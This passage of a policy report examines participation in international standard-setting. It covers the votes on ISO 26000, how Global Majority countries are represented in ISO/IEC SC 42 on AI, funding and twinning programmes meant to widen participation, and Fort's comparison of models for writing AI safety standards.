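| OOXML, March 2008 | 75% | 14% |
| ISO 26000, committee draft, March 2009 | 67% | No limit at this stage |
| ISO 26000, enquiry draft, February 2010 | 79% | 23% |
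| ISO 26000, final draft, September 2010 | 93% | 6% |

The committee draft got exactly two-thirds of the votes, 46 out of 69. According to *CD voting results* (2009), Fiji, Jamaica and Mauritius voted against it, as did China, India and the United States. Almost all the Arab states opposed the enquiry draft, which would have failed if two more countries had voted no instead of yes. The drafters then changed a provision on discrimination on the grounds of sexual orientation (the published text refers to "personal relationships" instead), and seven Arab states, including Saudi Arabia, switched to yes. China also switched.

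Pro Bono Australia's *Social Responsibility Standard* (2010) gives the final result as 66 countries in favour and five against, with 11 abstentions. The United States, India, Luxembourg, Cuba and Turkey voted against, and Luxembourg's vote counted as much as India's.

Some of these votes plainly reflected governments' interests. IHRB's *ISO 26000 new standard for human rights* reports that China, worried about the human rights content, had lobbied other countries through political channels to vote against earlier drafts. India feared that the standard would harm its economy by demanding labour conditions it could not yet provide. This objection can be read as a government resisting protection for its own workers or as a poor country opposing a trade barrier, and both readings are probably partly true. India also appealed against an annex listing private social responsibility schemes, but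 ISO's technical management board dismissed the appeal.

The change on sexual orientation is the hardest part of the case for anyone who favours broad participation. Seven governments used their votes to change the text, as they should be able to under the consent argument. But gay workers had the most to lose from the change, including those in the countries that had asked for it, and their governments were not speaking for them. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, no amount of agreement would excuse a text that violated basic rights. Naming a ground of discrimination less clearly in voluntary guidance is a smaller wrong, but it is still a wrong that came with getting to 93 percent.

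ISO also decided at the outset that nobody could be certified to ISO 26000. Under the standard's text, any offer of certification is a misrepresentation, and within two months of publication the international forum of accreditation bodies resolved not to allow accredited certificates. The ban removed a source of income for auditors. It also removed a worry for small exporters, since some companies in developing countries had reported trouble finding recognised certifiers. To calm fears about trade, the drafters added a statement that the standard should not count as an "international standard" in WTO disputes. As a result, nearly everyone approved ISO 26000, but it has much less force than ISO/IEC 42001. The trade disclaimer is fairly good evidence that broad agreement can weaken a standard. The ban on certification is weaker evidence, because it was part of the original proposal.

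Participation also appeared weaker within some countries than at the international level. In a survey of 43 experts from 33 countries, only half of those from developing countries thought that all six groups took part in their mirror committee, compared with 76 percent of those from developed countries. The International Organisation of Employers complained that national bodies had often chosen experts without properly consulting the groups they were meant to represent. The chair and vice-chair both worked for companies. The chair's employer, the Brazilian paper manufacturer Suzano, also donated to the fund that helped under-represented participants take part. ISO had rules for accepting large donations, and Diller reports no evidence that Suzano got anything in return.

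### Which kind of breadth adds legitimacy

OOXML and ISO 26000 involved about the same number of countries, 104 and 99, so a headcount can't explain why one left such bitterness and the other ended in near-consensus. (The numbers don't measure quite the same thing either. The first counts countries that were allowed to vote, and the second counts countries that sent someone.)

Much seems to depend on when countries join. Those that join early can question what a standard is for, as countries in the ISO 26000 group did. The OOXML voters, who came in after Microsoft had designed the format, could only accept it, reject it or ask for fixes. For an AI test, joining early would mean helping to choose the languages and settings before anyone sets a pass mark.

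Participants also have to be informed, which depends mostly on preparation in their own countries. A delegate whose national mirror committee includes nurses and trade unionists can tell a working group things it doesn't know. If the committee's members don't take part, she can contribute only her own knowledge.

Participating countries also have to be able to change the text. The best evidence that they can is a record of drafts that changed after particular countries objected. Both cases have such a record, though in OOXML the changes were made in a rushed final week. Formal appeals were much less useful, and Global Majority countries lost all five they brought across the two cases. A country that wants to influence a standard would probably do better to focus on the drafting and the ballots than to count on an appeal.

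Finally, participants have to be independent of the sponsor. This is the condition that OOXML most clearly put in doubt. It is also the hardest to check from outside, because a membership list doesn't show who briefed a delegate or paid for her flight. AI committees will struggle to meet this condition because companies employ so many of the relevant experts. Publishing each expert's employer and source of funding would let a regulator in Abuja see whether 40 countries had reached a view separately or had mostly repeated one company's view, though it would not make the experts independent.

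Participation that meets all four conditions gives a country a good reason to accept a standard it would have written differently. It gives a weaker reason to people whose government traded away their protection, and they may have a legitimate complaint even if every country voted for it.

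## Which countries take part in writing AI standards

In 2019, SC 42 had no participating members from Africa or Latin America. Developing countries now make up about a third of the committee, but they hold a much smaller share of its leadership posts. Other evidence suggests that many of them vote on AI standards but do little of the writing.

### Membership

| Date | Participating members | Observing members |
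|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 22 | 14 |
| December 2020 | 31 | 16 |
| August 2024 | 39 | 26 |
| September 2025 | 49 | 26 |

The 2019 figures come from a list that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 presented that year, and the 2020 figures come from ISO. The latest figures are in the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), which attributes part of the recent growth to observers that took on the duties of full participation. Participating members can lose their status if they miss a main ballot, so most of the 49 participating members presumably at least vote or abstain.

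Of the 22 participating members in 2019, 19 were high-income countries by the World Bank's classification. The other three were China, India and Russia. Kenya, South Africa, Argentina, Mexico and the Philippines were observers, and Nigeria was neither a participating member nor an observer.

The committee had become more varied by about 2024. The later column below covers 41 countries with participating status around that time, two more than the August total.

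| Region | 2019 | About 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Russia and Turkey | 14 | 21 |
| East, South and Southeast Asia, and Australia | 5 | 8 |
| Africa | 0 | 5 |
| North America | 2 | 2 |
| Middle East | 1 | 2 |
| Central Asia and the Caucasus | 0 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 1 |

Thirteen of the 41 members were middle- or low-income countries, close to the business plan's figure of 33 percent for developing countries in 2025. The five African members were the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe, and Ecuador was the only Latin American member. Neither Nigeria nor Kenya was a member, although Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. European countries had about half of the votes that count towards the two-thirds rule, enough to block a draft if they agreed, while African countries had about an eighth.

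### Attendance

SC 42 held its seventeenth plenary in Singapore in April 2026. Two Singaporean government agencies, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, expected more than 35 national bodies, roughly half of the committee's members, and over 250 experts to attend, according to their announcement, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The announcement names seven of the countries, of which only China might belong to the Global Majority.

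The parent committee, JTC 1, publishes the names of the countries that attend its plenaries. These lists are only a proxy for work on AI, because JTC 1 covers all of information technology and a country could skip its plenaries and still work hard on AI. But they show which national bodies can regularly send someone to a week of meetings abroad. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) lists 47 participating and 58 observing members. The table sorts the countries present by income, using the reports on the meetings in Chengdu (ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025)) and São Paulo (ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026)).

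| Countries present | Chengdu, November 2025 | São Paulo, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 27 | 25 |
| of which high-income | 17 | 20 |
| of which middle-income | 10 | 5 |
| of which low-income | 0 | 0 |
| Observing members | 3 | 1 |

Similar numbers of countries took part in the Chengdu and São Paulo meetings, but they were not all the same countries. Of the 17 high-income countries in Chengdu, all but Norway also went to São Paulo. Of the ten middle-income countries in Chengdu, Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and South Africa went to São Paulo, while Belarus, Ecuador, Iran, Lebanon and Zimbabwe did not.

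Two meetings are a small sample, and distance doesn't explain the pattern very well, since Ecuador is much closer to São Paulo than to Chengdu. Still, irregular attendance is a handicap when a standard takes three or four years to write. A delegate who comes to every second meeting has to find out what the others agreed without her, and may reopen questions that they consider settled.

A list of countries also doesn't show how many people each one sends. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, more than 100 delegates attended the Chengdu meeting, and 29 of them were Chinese. China probably sent more people than usual because it was the host, but most countries could not send 29 even to a meeting at home.

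### Comments and drafting

The number of comments each country submits, and how many the committee accepts, would be a better measure of influence than attendance. SC 42's business plan doesn't include these counts. It reports more than 800 experts across the committee, or about 16 for each participating member, but doesn't break the total down by country, so the average is a weak guide to how many experts a typical member has.

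Registered experts may also do no work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* records the Bureau's check on the experts it had nominated. The first four experts listed, all for the working group on foundational standards, had offered to contribute to particular projects. Two replied and stayed on the list. The other two are marked "No further response", and the Bureau noted that one of them had left his organisation and should be removed.

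The entries show that a total such as 800 can easily overstate how many people are active. Four people are far too few, though, to estimate the share of India's experts who are inactive, let alone the world's. India deserves some credit for checking, since a country that never checks might look more active on paper. Any participation target that counted nominations would have the same problem, because a national body could meet it just by registering 20 people.

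### Who holds the posts

Lists of office-holders are more informative, since someone who leads a working group almost certainly takes part in it. The business plan lists 19 posts as of September 2025. The most recent usable list of editors, in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), records those the committee reappointed for 11 projects in October 2020.

| Country | Posts, September 2025 | Projects edited, October 2020 |
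|---|---|---|
| United States | 4: chair, committee manager, two convenors | 0 |
| Ireland | 4: three convenors, one secretary | 0 |
| Japan | 3: two convenors, one secretary | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2 convenors | 4 |
| France | 1 convenor | 2 |
| China | 1 convenor | 1 |
| South Africa | 1 convenor | 0 |
| Australia, Italy and Switzerland | 1 convenor each | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 1 |
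| Total | 19 | 11 |

Seventeen of the 19 posts belong to high-income countries. South Africa's convenor helps lead a joint group on natural language processing as the representative of ISO's committee on language and terminology, so SC 42 itself has filled no posts from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The pattern is similar among editors. The risk guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, and the terminology standard each had a German editor.

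The committee has had the same American chair since its creation, and ISO lists his term as running until the end of 2027. Other posts have new holders from time to time, but these are often people who already help run the groups. Three of the convenors, from China, Ireland and Japan, had previously served as secretaries of SC 42 working groups. In 2025 an Irish convenor replaced a Canadian one in the group on foundational standards, which produced ISO/IEC 42001.

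Choosing experienced convenors is sensible because the job requires knowledge of the procedure. The World Bank also finds that ISO standards come out three to four months sooner on average when a high-income country holds the secretariat, though this is a correlation and may reflect larger staffs. But relying on experience keeps the posts in the same countries, because even with open calls for convenors, the most likely candidates have already spent a few years as a secretary or editor.

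Ireland has about five million people and as many posts as the United States. This is encouraging for small countries, but Ireland is also rich and hosts the European offices of many large technology companies, so it doesn't show that a small, poor country could do the same.

### China

China's position in SC 42 is weaker than its reputation in AI suggests. It holds one of the 19 posts, as leader of the group on computational approaches, and previously also supplied the secretary of the group on use cases.

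It has more influence elsewhere in JTC 1. SESEC's account of the Chengdu meeting, which relies on a Chinese source, says that Chinese experts:

- chair the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces;
- lead the working group on smart cities and an advisory group on uncrewed aircraft;
- lead a new group on neuromorphic computing, which China had proposed.

They also led the work on two of the three technology reports that JTC 1 decided to publish there. These posts matter for future standards because such reports and study groups often come before a formal proposal. But the posts have not given China control of the topics. Japan, the United States and Britain questioned the scope of the brain-computer subcommittee, and its Chinese chair had to answer them.

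China says that it leads 78 AI standards. The figure presumably includes work in bodies other than SC 42, such as the ITU. SC 42 had 40 published standards and 61 active projects in September 2025, and it is hard to believe, given the posts above, that China led more than three-quarters of them.

China also has far more people to draw on than most members. SESEC's *SAC/SC42(Artificial Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025* reports that China's national AI standards committee brought together over 400 representatives for three days of meetings. By comparison, SC 42's plenaries attract about 250 people worldwide, half of them online.

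Counting China as part of the Global Majority makes little difference to lists of countries but a large difference to lists of posts. The next table leaves out Saudi Arabia, whose inclusion would raise the São Paulo figures by four percentage points, and Belarus, which is middle-income but European.

| Global Majority share of | With China | Without China |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42's members, September 2025 | About 33% | About 32% |
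| JTC 1 participating members in Chengdu | 33% (9 of 27) | 30% (8 of 27) |
| JTC 1 participating members in São Paulo | 20% (5 of 25) | 16% (4 of 25) |
| Projects edited in SC 42, October 2020 | 18% (2 of 11) | 9% (1 of 11) |
| SC 42's posts, September 2025 | 11% (2 of 19) | 5% (1 of 19) |

(The first row uses SC 42's own category of developing countries and assumes that it includes China.)

The rows have different dates and two of them cover the parent committee, so the exact drop from one row to the next means little. But the gap between the first and last rows is too large for these differences to explain. For comparison, about seven billion of the world's eight billion people live in developing countries, according to the World Bank Group's *Who Writes the Rules?*.

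If China took over one convenor post from a country outside the Global Majority, the Global Majority's total would rise from two to three, but Nigeria would be no better represented. A Chinese convenor may be more likely than an American one to notice when a draft makes Western assumptions about language. However, China has large AI companies, so its interests are often closer to those of the United States than to those of a country that buys its AI abroad. It therefore seems best to give totals both with and without China.

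### The gap across ISO

Between March and June 2025, the World Bank and ISO surveyed all 173 national standards bodies in ISO about their participation in ISO as a whole, and 116 replied (World Bank, 2025). The bodies reported how many committees they took part in during 2024 and how many delegates they sent to plenary meetings. The last column below divides the average number of delegates by the average number of committees.

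| Income group | Replies | Committees: mean (median) | Delegates: mean (median) | Delegates per committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 24 | 20 (3) | 9 (1) | 0.5 |
| Lower-middle | 28 of 42 | 41 (5) | 14 (3) | 0.3 |
| Upper-middle | 34 of 47 | 125 (48) | 65 (5) | 0.5 |
| High | 41 of 60 | 228 (70) | 525 (58) | 2.3 |

Standards bodies in high-income countries take part in an average of 228 committees, compared with 20 for those in low-income countries. These averages are the figures usually quoted, but a few active bodies raise both of them, so the medians describe a typical country better. The median is 70 committees for high-income bodies and three for low-income ones, a ratio of about 23 to one instead of 11 to one. Five of the 13 low-income bodies took part in none. The real gap is wider if the bodies that didn't reply are also the least active.

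The World Bank also gives these averages as percentages, with low-income countries in 7 percent of ISO's technical committees and high-income countries in 84 percent. These figures seem to use ISO's 270 technical committees as the total, but the survey apparently also counted ISO's 509 subcommittees. The true shares may therefore be a good deal lower for both groups, though the ratio between them is more reliable.

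Delegates, like the posts in SC 42, are unevenly distributed among countries. High-income countries send more than two delegates for every committee they belong to, while countries in the other income groups send about one for every two or three committees. In 2024, the typical standards body in a low-income country sent one delegate in total to ISO's plenary meetings.

Information technology is the most unequal of the 16 sectors that the World Bank examined. Low-income countries make up 1.4 percent of the countries on the sector's committees and high-income countries 86 percent. In food and agriculture, the low-income share is 13 percent. Developing countries are fairly well represented on SC 42 for this sector, at about a third of its members compared with at most about 14 percent on a typical information technology committee. This may be because AI interests governments more than subjects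 such as character sets or optical discs.

### Why countries stay away

The World Bank's *International standards proliferate reshaping global economy* (2025) attributes the gap in participation to a lack of resources and expertise. This is surely right, but a country that lacks money for flights needs different help from one that lacks engineers.

Membership fees are probably not the main obstacle to joining SC 42, ISO's AI committee. ISO has 130 full members, but only 75 national bodies belong to SC 42, so at least 55 bodies pay for full ISO membership but don't take part in the committee, even as observers.

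Travel is a more plausible obstacle. SC 42 held nine of its first 15 plenaries in person, four in Asia, four in Europe and one in California. An expert from Accra or Lima had to cross an ocean or a continent to attend any of these in person. JTC 1 wants to hold more virtual meetings so that more members can participate, and people can already attend SC 42's plenaries online.

The experience of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core standards, suggests that lowering the cost of taking part doesn't by itself produce broad participation. The IETF makes its decisions by email to save people the cost of travelling, but the World Bank reports that 80 percent of its 7,831 participants in 2024 were from Europe and North America.

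Staff time may be the larger obstacle to taking part. Regular IETF participants spend about nine hours a week on its work, and the organisation estimates that it takes 15 to 20 years to understand its processes well. SC 42 has five working groups and six active joint groups. If each also took nine hours a week, a country following all of them would need 99 hours a week, or about two and a half full-time specialists. This is a rough guess, and SC 42's groups may take less time. But the committee's own business plan lists "call fatigue" and overlapping meetings as a problem, and the committee has surveyed national bodies about their difficulties.

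In rich countries, companies usually pay for the time delegates spend on standards work. Private-sector representatives make up 57 percent of delegates from high-income countries and only 20 percent of those from low-income countries. For staff of national standards bodies, the shares are 13 percent and 49 percent. A company that sells AI software can justify paying an engineer for nine hours of this work a week because a badly written clause could cost it much more. A standards official in a poor country may have to cover AI alongside several other subjects, but is less likely to depend on a company with a stake in the text.

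Companies also influence which committees a country joins. National standards bodies in high-income countries join mainly because an industry asks them to. Bodies in low-income countries more often follow a national strategy (54 percent) or a direct government decision (46 percent). Where few firms build AI, nobody may ask the national body to join SC 42, even though thousands of people there might be subject to AI systems from abroad. Civil society could ask instead, but no low-income body in the survey named it as an important influence, compared with 29 percent of high-income ones.

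A shortage of AI specialists also makes participation harder. The few who could contribute are in demand from employers, universities and their own governments. Those who change jobs may stop working on standards, as one of the Indian experts did, which is a large loss for a country with only three suitable people.

Language also affects participation, but less uniformly. Drafting in English gives native speakers an advantage, and Australia, Britain, Ireland and the United States hold 11 of SC 42's 19 posts. Working in English is an extra burden for an expert from Senegal or Peru. But language doesn't explain why Nigeria and Kenya are absent, since English is an official language in both, and Japan holds three posts despite the language barrier.

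Some national standards bodies join committees mainly to learn. Asked about the benefits of taking part, 69 percent of bodies from low-income countries mentioned cooperation with other countries, and 46 percent mentioned finding out about standards they might adopt. A country with these aims can get most of what it wants by reading the drafts and attending occasionally, so low activity is not always a sign of exclusion. However, 62 percent of bodies from low-income countries also said that influencing the content of standards was important, compared with 83 percent of those from high-income countries, a much smaller gap than the one in the number of delegates they send.

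## What funding, training and twinning have achieved

If countries stay away from standards committees because they lack money, staff and specialists, the obvious remedy is to supply some of each. Several programmes have tried this since the early 2000s. They mostly count activity, such as trips funded and people trained, but this is weak evidence of success because a programme can fund many trips without changing any standard. Influence is harder to count. It would show up in the comments a committee accepts, the projects a country proposes and the posts its experts hold.

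### Paying for travel to food standards meetings

Codex, the food standards body in the sardines case, has made one of the longest-running attempts to widen participation. Its two parent agencies, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), set up the Codex Trust Fund to help some 120 developing and transition countries take part. The fund had a target of $40 million and was planned to run for 12 years, according to UN News' *$40 million UN trust fund to help poor countries food safety forum*. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* reports that it received only $18 million, from 15 member states.

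FAO reports that the Codex Trust Fund supported over 2,300 participants in Codex work and trained over 1,200 people between 2004 and 2015. Even with training costs included, the fund spent less than $8,000 per supported participant. At that rate, sending one person from each of 20 countries to two SC 42 plenaries a year would cost about $310,000. Paying for travel is therefore fairly cheap by the standards of aid budgets.

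Evaluators examined the fund between June 2014 and February 2015, according to WHO (2025). *Public health round-up*, published in WHO's *Bulletin* in 2015, reported their finding that the fund had substantially increased participation. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, because Codex membership had grown considerably since the early 1990s and developing countries made up a significant share of it, according to FAO.

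The fund's manager, Catherine Mulholland, thought the trips had worked as a "catalyst" by showing delegates how Codex operates. But she also listed domestic obstacles that funding travel doesn't remove: national Codex structures functioned poorly, they had little political or economic support, and people did not understand the procedures. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* found that 134 of the 189 Codex members attended the Codex nutrition committee from 2009 to 2019, but that participation was still higher among middle- and high-income countries.

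### From plane tickets to national committees

FAO and WHO designed a second fund to address the obstacles countries faced at home. It began in 2016 and needed $3.3 million a year for 12 years to support each eligible country at least once. FAO records that some Codex members had wanted the first fund to pay for training and national committees as well as attendance at meetings, while others insisted that it pay only for attendance.

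The second fund started 43 projects involving 62 countries. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* credits it with greater participation by low- and middle-income countries in proposing work, presenting national positions and submitting data. These activities are a much better sign of influence than the number of trips, but the page gives no totals, so readers can't tell how large the increase was.

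In October 2025 the Codex committee on spices agreed to forward a standard for large cardamom for adoption. Bhutan had chaired the work, with Nepal and India as co-chairs, and FAO presents this as a success for the region's technical capacity. Bhutan has fewer than a million people, but large cardamom is an important crop in the eastern Himalayas and minor almost everywhere else.

By then the fund was running out of money. It had already suspended its 2024 call for applications, according to WHO's *suspension of 2024 call for application for CTF2 support*. Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025) reports that no new projects could start and that several active ones had paused. In November 2025, WHO told the Codex executive committee that it would phase the fund out, although the original plan ran to 2027. Members said alternatives were urgently needed, according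 to *Informe de participación* (Lasso Cruz, 2025), a report by Costa Rica's Codex secretary. The committee recommended only that the full Commission encourage members to consider how to support eligible countries, according to FAO's *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission*.

The closure will test the second fund's design. When a fund pays only for travel, attendance is likely to fall once the money stops. A working national committee is more likely to survive, provided its own government keeps it going. If most of the 62 countries are still submitting comments and data in 2028, the approach will have worked as its designers hoped.

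Even a well-prepared country can face delays if there are too few experts to assess its submissions. Lasso Cruz reports that the expert group on pesticide residues can assess only about 20 compounds a year, while demand exceeds 40. A standards body that helps more countries contribute also has to fund the review of their submissions.

### ISO's Action Plans

ISO runs its support through DEVCO, its committee on developing country matters. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/DEVCO*, the committee's main tasks are to recommend an Action Plan to the ISO Council for approval, monitor how ISO carries it out, and advise the Council on matters that affect developing countries. About three-quarters of ISO's members come from these countries.

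Under the 2021–2025 plan, ISO's *LDC Programme Expansion* let each participating member from the least developed countries choose up to four themes from a list. For the theme of good standardisation practice, a national body first assesses itself. An expert then reviews the assessment, identifies gaps and draws up a work plan, and workshops or training courses follow.

The plan for 2026–2030 is ISO's fifth since 2005. ISO sets three aims in it:

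- stronger national standards bodies, including better digital tools;
- more active participation by developing countries in writing standards and running ISO;
- wider use of ISO standards in developing countries.

The activities include online courses, workshops, coaching, sponsorships, twinning and in-country advisory services. Under the second aim, ISO also wants to help members write their own proposals for new standards. This seems particularly worthwhile because a proposer nominates the project leader and is expected to supply the first draft.

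The plan's priorities are trade, food security and climate change. Developing countries named AI as a fourth priority, but the plan mentions AI standards only under its third aim, among the standards whose requirements and use people should learn about. A Kenyan official might therefore find it easier to get a course on applying ISO/IEC 42001 than help with changing its next edition. However, the plan does not rule out support for work in SC 42, and a country could still ask for it.

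The published plan contains no budget. It says that every level, from activities to long-term impact, has performance indicators, but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't easily check whether ISO is measuring comments and posts or only course attendance. An ISO fundraising leaflet, *Journey to a sustainable future*, quotes an external evaluation from October 2019 that called the programme an "up-to-date comprehensive package". ISO chose the quotation, which praises what the programme offers but doesn't address its effects.

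The World Bank's survey found that, after 19 years of Action Plans, the typical standards body in a low-income country took part in three ISO committees and sent one delegate to plenaries in 2024. These figures are only a rough guide to what the plans achieved, because participation might have been even lower without ISO's help. A fair test would compare countries that received a lot of support with similar ones that received little. But if the plans had made a large difference in the poorest countries, the figures would probably be higher.

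### Twinning and a standard for toilets

In a twinning arrangement, an experienced national body and a less experienced one share a secretariat, a convenorship or the work of an ordinary participating member. They agree in advance who does what, and the experienced partner usually takes the lead, so the newcomer can learn the job without putting the committee's work at risk. Unlike a training course, twinning places the newcomer among the people who decide agendas and deadlines. The danger is that the experienced partner does everything and the newcomer is a partner in name only.

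The most encouraging example is ISO/PC 305, a committee that ISO created in 2016 to write a standard for toilets that treat waste on site, without sewers. The American and Senegalese national bodies ran its secretariat together, and the standard, ISO 30500, came out in 2018. Many African countries joined the work, whereas SC 42 still had no participating members from Africa in 2019.

The difference has three plausible explanations. Sanitation mattered directly to the countries that joined, since most people in sub-Saharan Africa have no sewer connection. Senegal shared the leadership, as Brazil had for ISO 26000. And the Gates Foundation, which had been paying engineers to develop toilets of this kind since 2011, supported the work. All three factors were present at once, so this case can't show how much each contributed. The cardamom standard suggests that the subject matters a lot, because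 in that case too, small countries led on something they knew better than richer countries did.

The sanitation example is only partly encouraging for AI. The American body that runs SC 42's secretariat has already shared one with Senegal, for the sanitation work. But most African countries buy their AI abroad, and a general standard on AI management may seem remote to them. A project on testing chatbots in African languages would be closer to the sanitation case.

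### The IEC programmes and the African standards organisation

The IEC has run its own affiliate programme since 2001 for developing countries that are not members. The programme charges no fee, and more than 80 countries participate. They can adopt a limited number of IEC standards free of charge and comment on drafts, but they can't vote. The IEC also opened a regional centre for Africa in Nairobi in 2015 to promote its standards and help African countries take part.

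The affiliate programme probably matters less for AI than ISO's support, because a full ISO member such as Nigeria can vote on SC 42's drafts without joining the IEC. The programme's free standards are more useful to a small regulator whose main difficulty is paying for documents.

In 2025, ISO agreed to cooperate with the African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO), which brings together national standards bodies and harmonises standards across the continent. The agreement does not by itself give ARSO's members influence over AI standards, but it could lead to influence if they used it to study AI drafts together and to organise the blocking votes that countries outside SC 42 can cast.

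### Which programmes can show influence

| Programme | Activity | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| First Codex fund, 2004–2015 | Over 2,300 participants supported, over 1,200 people trained | Higher attendance, which makes influence possible |
| Second Codex fund, from 2016 | 43 projects involving 62 countries | More proposals and national positions, without totals |
| ISO Action Plans | Courses, sponsorships, twinning, advice | An aim of the plan, with unpublished indicators |
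| Twinned secretariat of PC 305 | Two national bodies shared the work | A share in one post and a published standard |
| IEC affiliate programme | More than 80 countries enrolled | Members may comment but not vote |

The second Codex fund comes closest to reporting influence, but its evidence is mostly a general statement and a few good stories. Better figures would not be hard to collect, though reporting only one of them would be misleading. Suppose ISO trained AI experts in ten countries. In the year before the course, these countries sent 30 comments to SC 42, which accepted six. In the year after, they sent 120 and it accepted 12. The number of comments would have quadrupled and the acceptance rate halved, from 20 to 10 percent, but the countries would have changed the text twice as often.

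Minutes of meetings can also show influence. In November 2025, the Codex executive committee discussed an EU proposal for work on new sources of food. Lasso Cruz reports that the African region wanted a definition that would not class traditional African foods as new, while other regions called the proposal too vague or worried about duplication. The committee asked the EU to revise the proposal. Evaluators could look for records like this, though this one doesn't show that any aid programme was responsible for the outcome.

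Checking results again after funding ends would also help. The Standards and Trade Development Facility, a partnership hosted by the WTO that funds work on food safety and on animal and plant health, aims to evaluate at least half of its completed projects two to three years after they close (STDF, 2026). ISO could adopt the same rule for its Action Plan without spending much.

### Who chooses the priorities and the delegates

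Critics object that donors choose what these programmes work on and who benefits. According to FAO, the group that set up the Codex fund had to balance the "sometimes conflicting wishes" of donor and recipient countries when it wrote the eligibility criteria. Similarly, the Gates Foundation chose the subject of the sanitation standard years before ISO took it up, although in that case the donor and many of the recipients wanted the same thing. They might not agree so easily on AI, where a donor country could prefer to fund courses on a standard its own companies already follow.

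As safeguards, ISO surveys its developing members about their needs and gives them a forum, DEVCO, in which to shape the plan. According to Lewis, the Peruvian national body led a DEVCO working group on how to identify the subjects of most interest to developing countries. However, the ISO Council gives final approval, and the members that pay and do the most have the most secure seats on it. Under the 2021–2025 plan, the least developed countries could choose their themes, but only from a list that others had written.

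The STDF goes further by letting developing-country experts help rank grant applications, alongside donors and the partner organisations. People involved in an application may not help rank it. But the chair and vice-chair choose the developing-country experts, and the chair in November 2025 came from a ministry in Germany, one of the donors. This looks like a reasonable arrangement that still leaves donors with a good deal of control.

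Recipient countries can protect themselves by choosing their delegates and positions at home. Costa Rica's national Codex committee, which includes government, business, academics and consumers, approved the position the country took to the full Commission in 2025. Such a mandate makes it harder for a sponsor to influence a delegate whose travel it pays for.

IBFAN, a network that campaigns on infant feeding, wants the Codex manual to require public funding of the Trust Fund. This would keep companies from paying for delegates through the fund, but not from paying their own employees to join national delegations. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* found that industry representatives commonly sat in these delegations.

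Donors can also do harm by withdrawing. The STDF needed about $7.1 million for its 2026 plan and had pledges of only $2.7 million in November 2025, and FAO has said it can't replace the Codex fund in any case. ISO's programme is somewhat safer, because it draws on ISO's core budget as well as voluntary payments and aid agencies. Paying for sponsored experts from that core budget would make it harder for any single donor to choose them or end their work halfway through a standard.

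## Choosing between a small expert group and a global forum

Bringing new countries into standards work takes years, and AI changes much faster. A few countries with AI safety institutes could write standards for the most advanced systems sooner, but other countries might then have to use standards they had no part in writing. Fort's 2024 proposal for the institutes is mostly about this trade-off. It is still a good place to start, though several of the facts behind it have changed.

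### Fort's criteria and models

Fort judges each way of writing standards by three criteria:

- Responsiveness is how quickly a group can write a standard and revise it as AI changes.
- Legitimacy depends on trust, a broad range of participants and endorsement by the relevant countries.
- Expertise is the technical knowledge needed to write requirements that are specific, feasible and possible to check.

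She then compares three groups of countries. The Seoul group would consist of the 11 original signatories of the Seoul Declaration of May 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members' institutes would write standards for their own countries through their international network. The US–China group would either add China to the whole Seoul group or consist of talks between China and the United States alone. In the global group, SC 42 would continue much as it does now, with the institutes advising the national bodies that vote there.

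| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul group | High | Low | High | Process and management; measurement and product testing, such as safety thresholds |
| US–China group | Medium | Medium | High | Process and management, such as incident response and recovery plans |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology; interfaces, such as shared methods for interpretability |

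Fort matches each kind of standard to a group according to how much agreement the standard needs. Countries with similar values can settle on a safety threshold fairly quickly. The United States and China have less in common, but each would gain from knowing what the other does after an accident. A vocabulary or an interface becomes more useful with every country that adopts it, so it belongs in the largest forum.

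Fort also discusses how feasible each model is, though she doesn't grade feasibility. SC 42 already exists, so working through it is easiest. The Seoul group would need institutes with wider mandates and more staff, and the US–China group would need strong political support. She would run all three at once and rely on the institutes to keep them consistent.

### Testing the grades

Fort uses each grade exactly once in the columns for responsiveness and legitimacy, so these columns work like rankings. This may explain why she grades the Seoul group's legitimacy "Low" even though she writes that exclusivity might "slightly decrease" it. A group can rank last of three and still be close behind the others. Someone who reads only the table would probably think the problem is more serious than Fort's argument suggests.

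It is harder to explain why the US–China group ranks above the Seoul group. Fort expects it to meet behind closed doors and mostly exclude industry, civil society and the Global Majority. If legitimacy depended only on how many countries take part, a group of two would come last. But Fort also expects standards with the support of the largest AI powers to spread internationally, and she names China as the country most likely to reject the Seoul group's work. Her grade must therefore reflect endorsement by the leading AI powers as well as breadth. (Population would give the same order, since the United States and China have about 1.75 billion people between them and the Seoul group about 1.1 billion, but Fort doesn't use this argument.)

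Endorsement by both the US and China would be useful to Nigeria, whose companies can buy chatbots from either country, because a test that developers in both accepted would cover more of the market than one that only American developers accepted. This is a reason to expect the standard to work well (output legitimacy), but Nigeria would have no more say in it than in a standard from the Seoul group (input legitimacy). It therefore seems clearer to give the US–China group two grades, low for input and medium or high for output.

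SC 42's low grade for expertise also matters a lot. If "High" is worth three points, "Medium" two and "Low" one, the Seoul group and the US–China group score seven each and SC 42 scores five. All three would tie if SC 42's expertise rose to "High". Fort doesn't add up her grades, and doing so would be a poor way to make the decision, but the totals show how much depends on whether the low grade is permanent.

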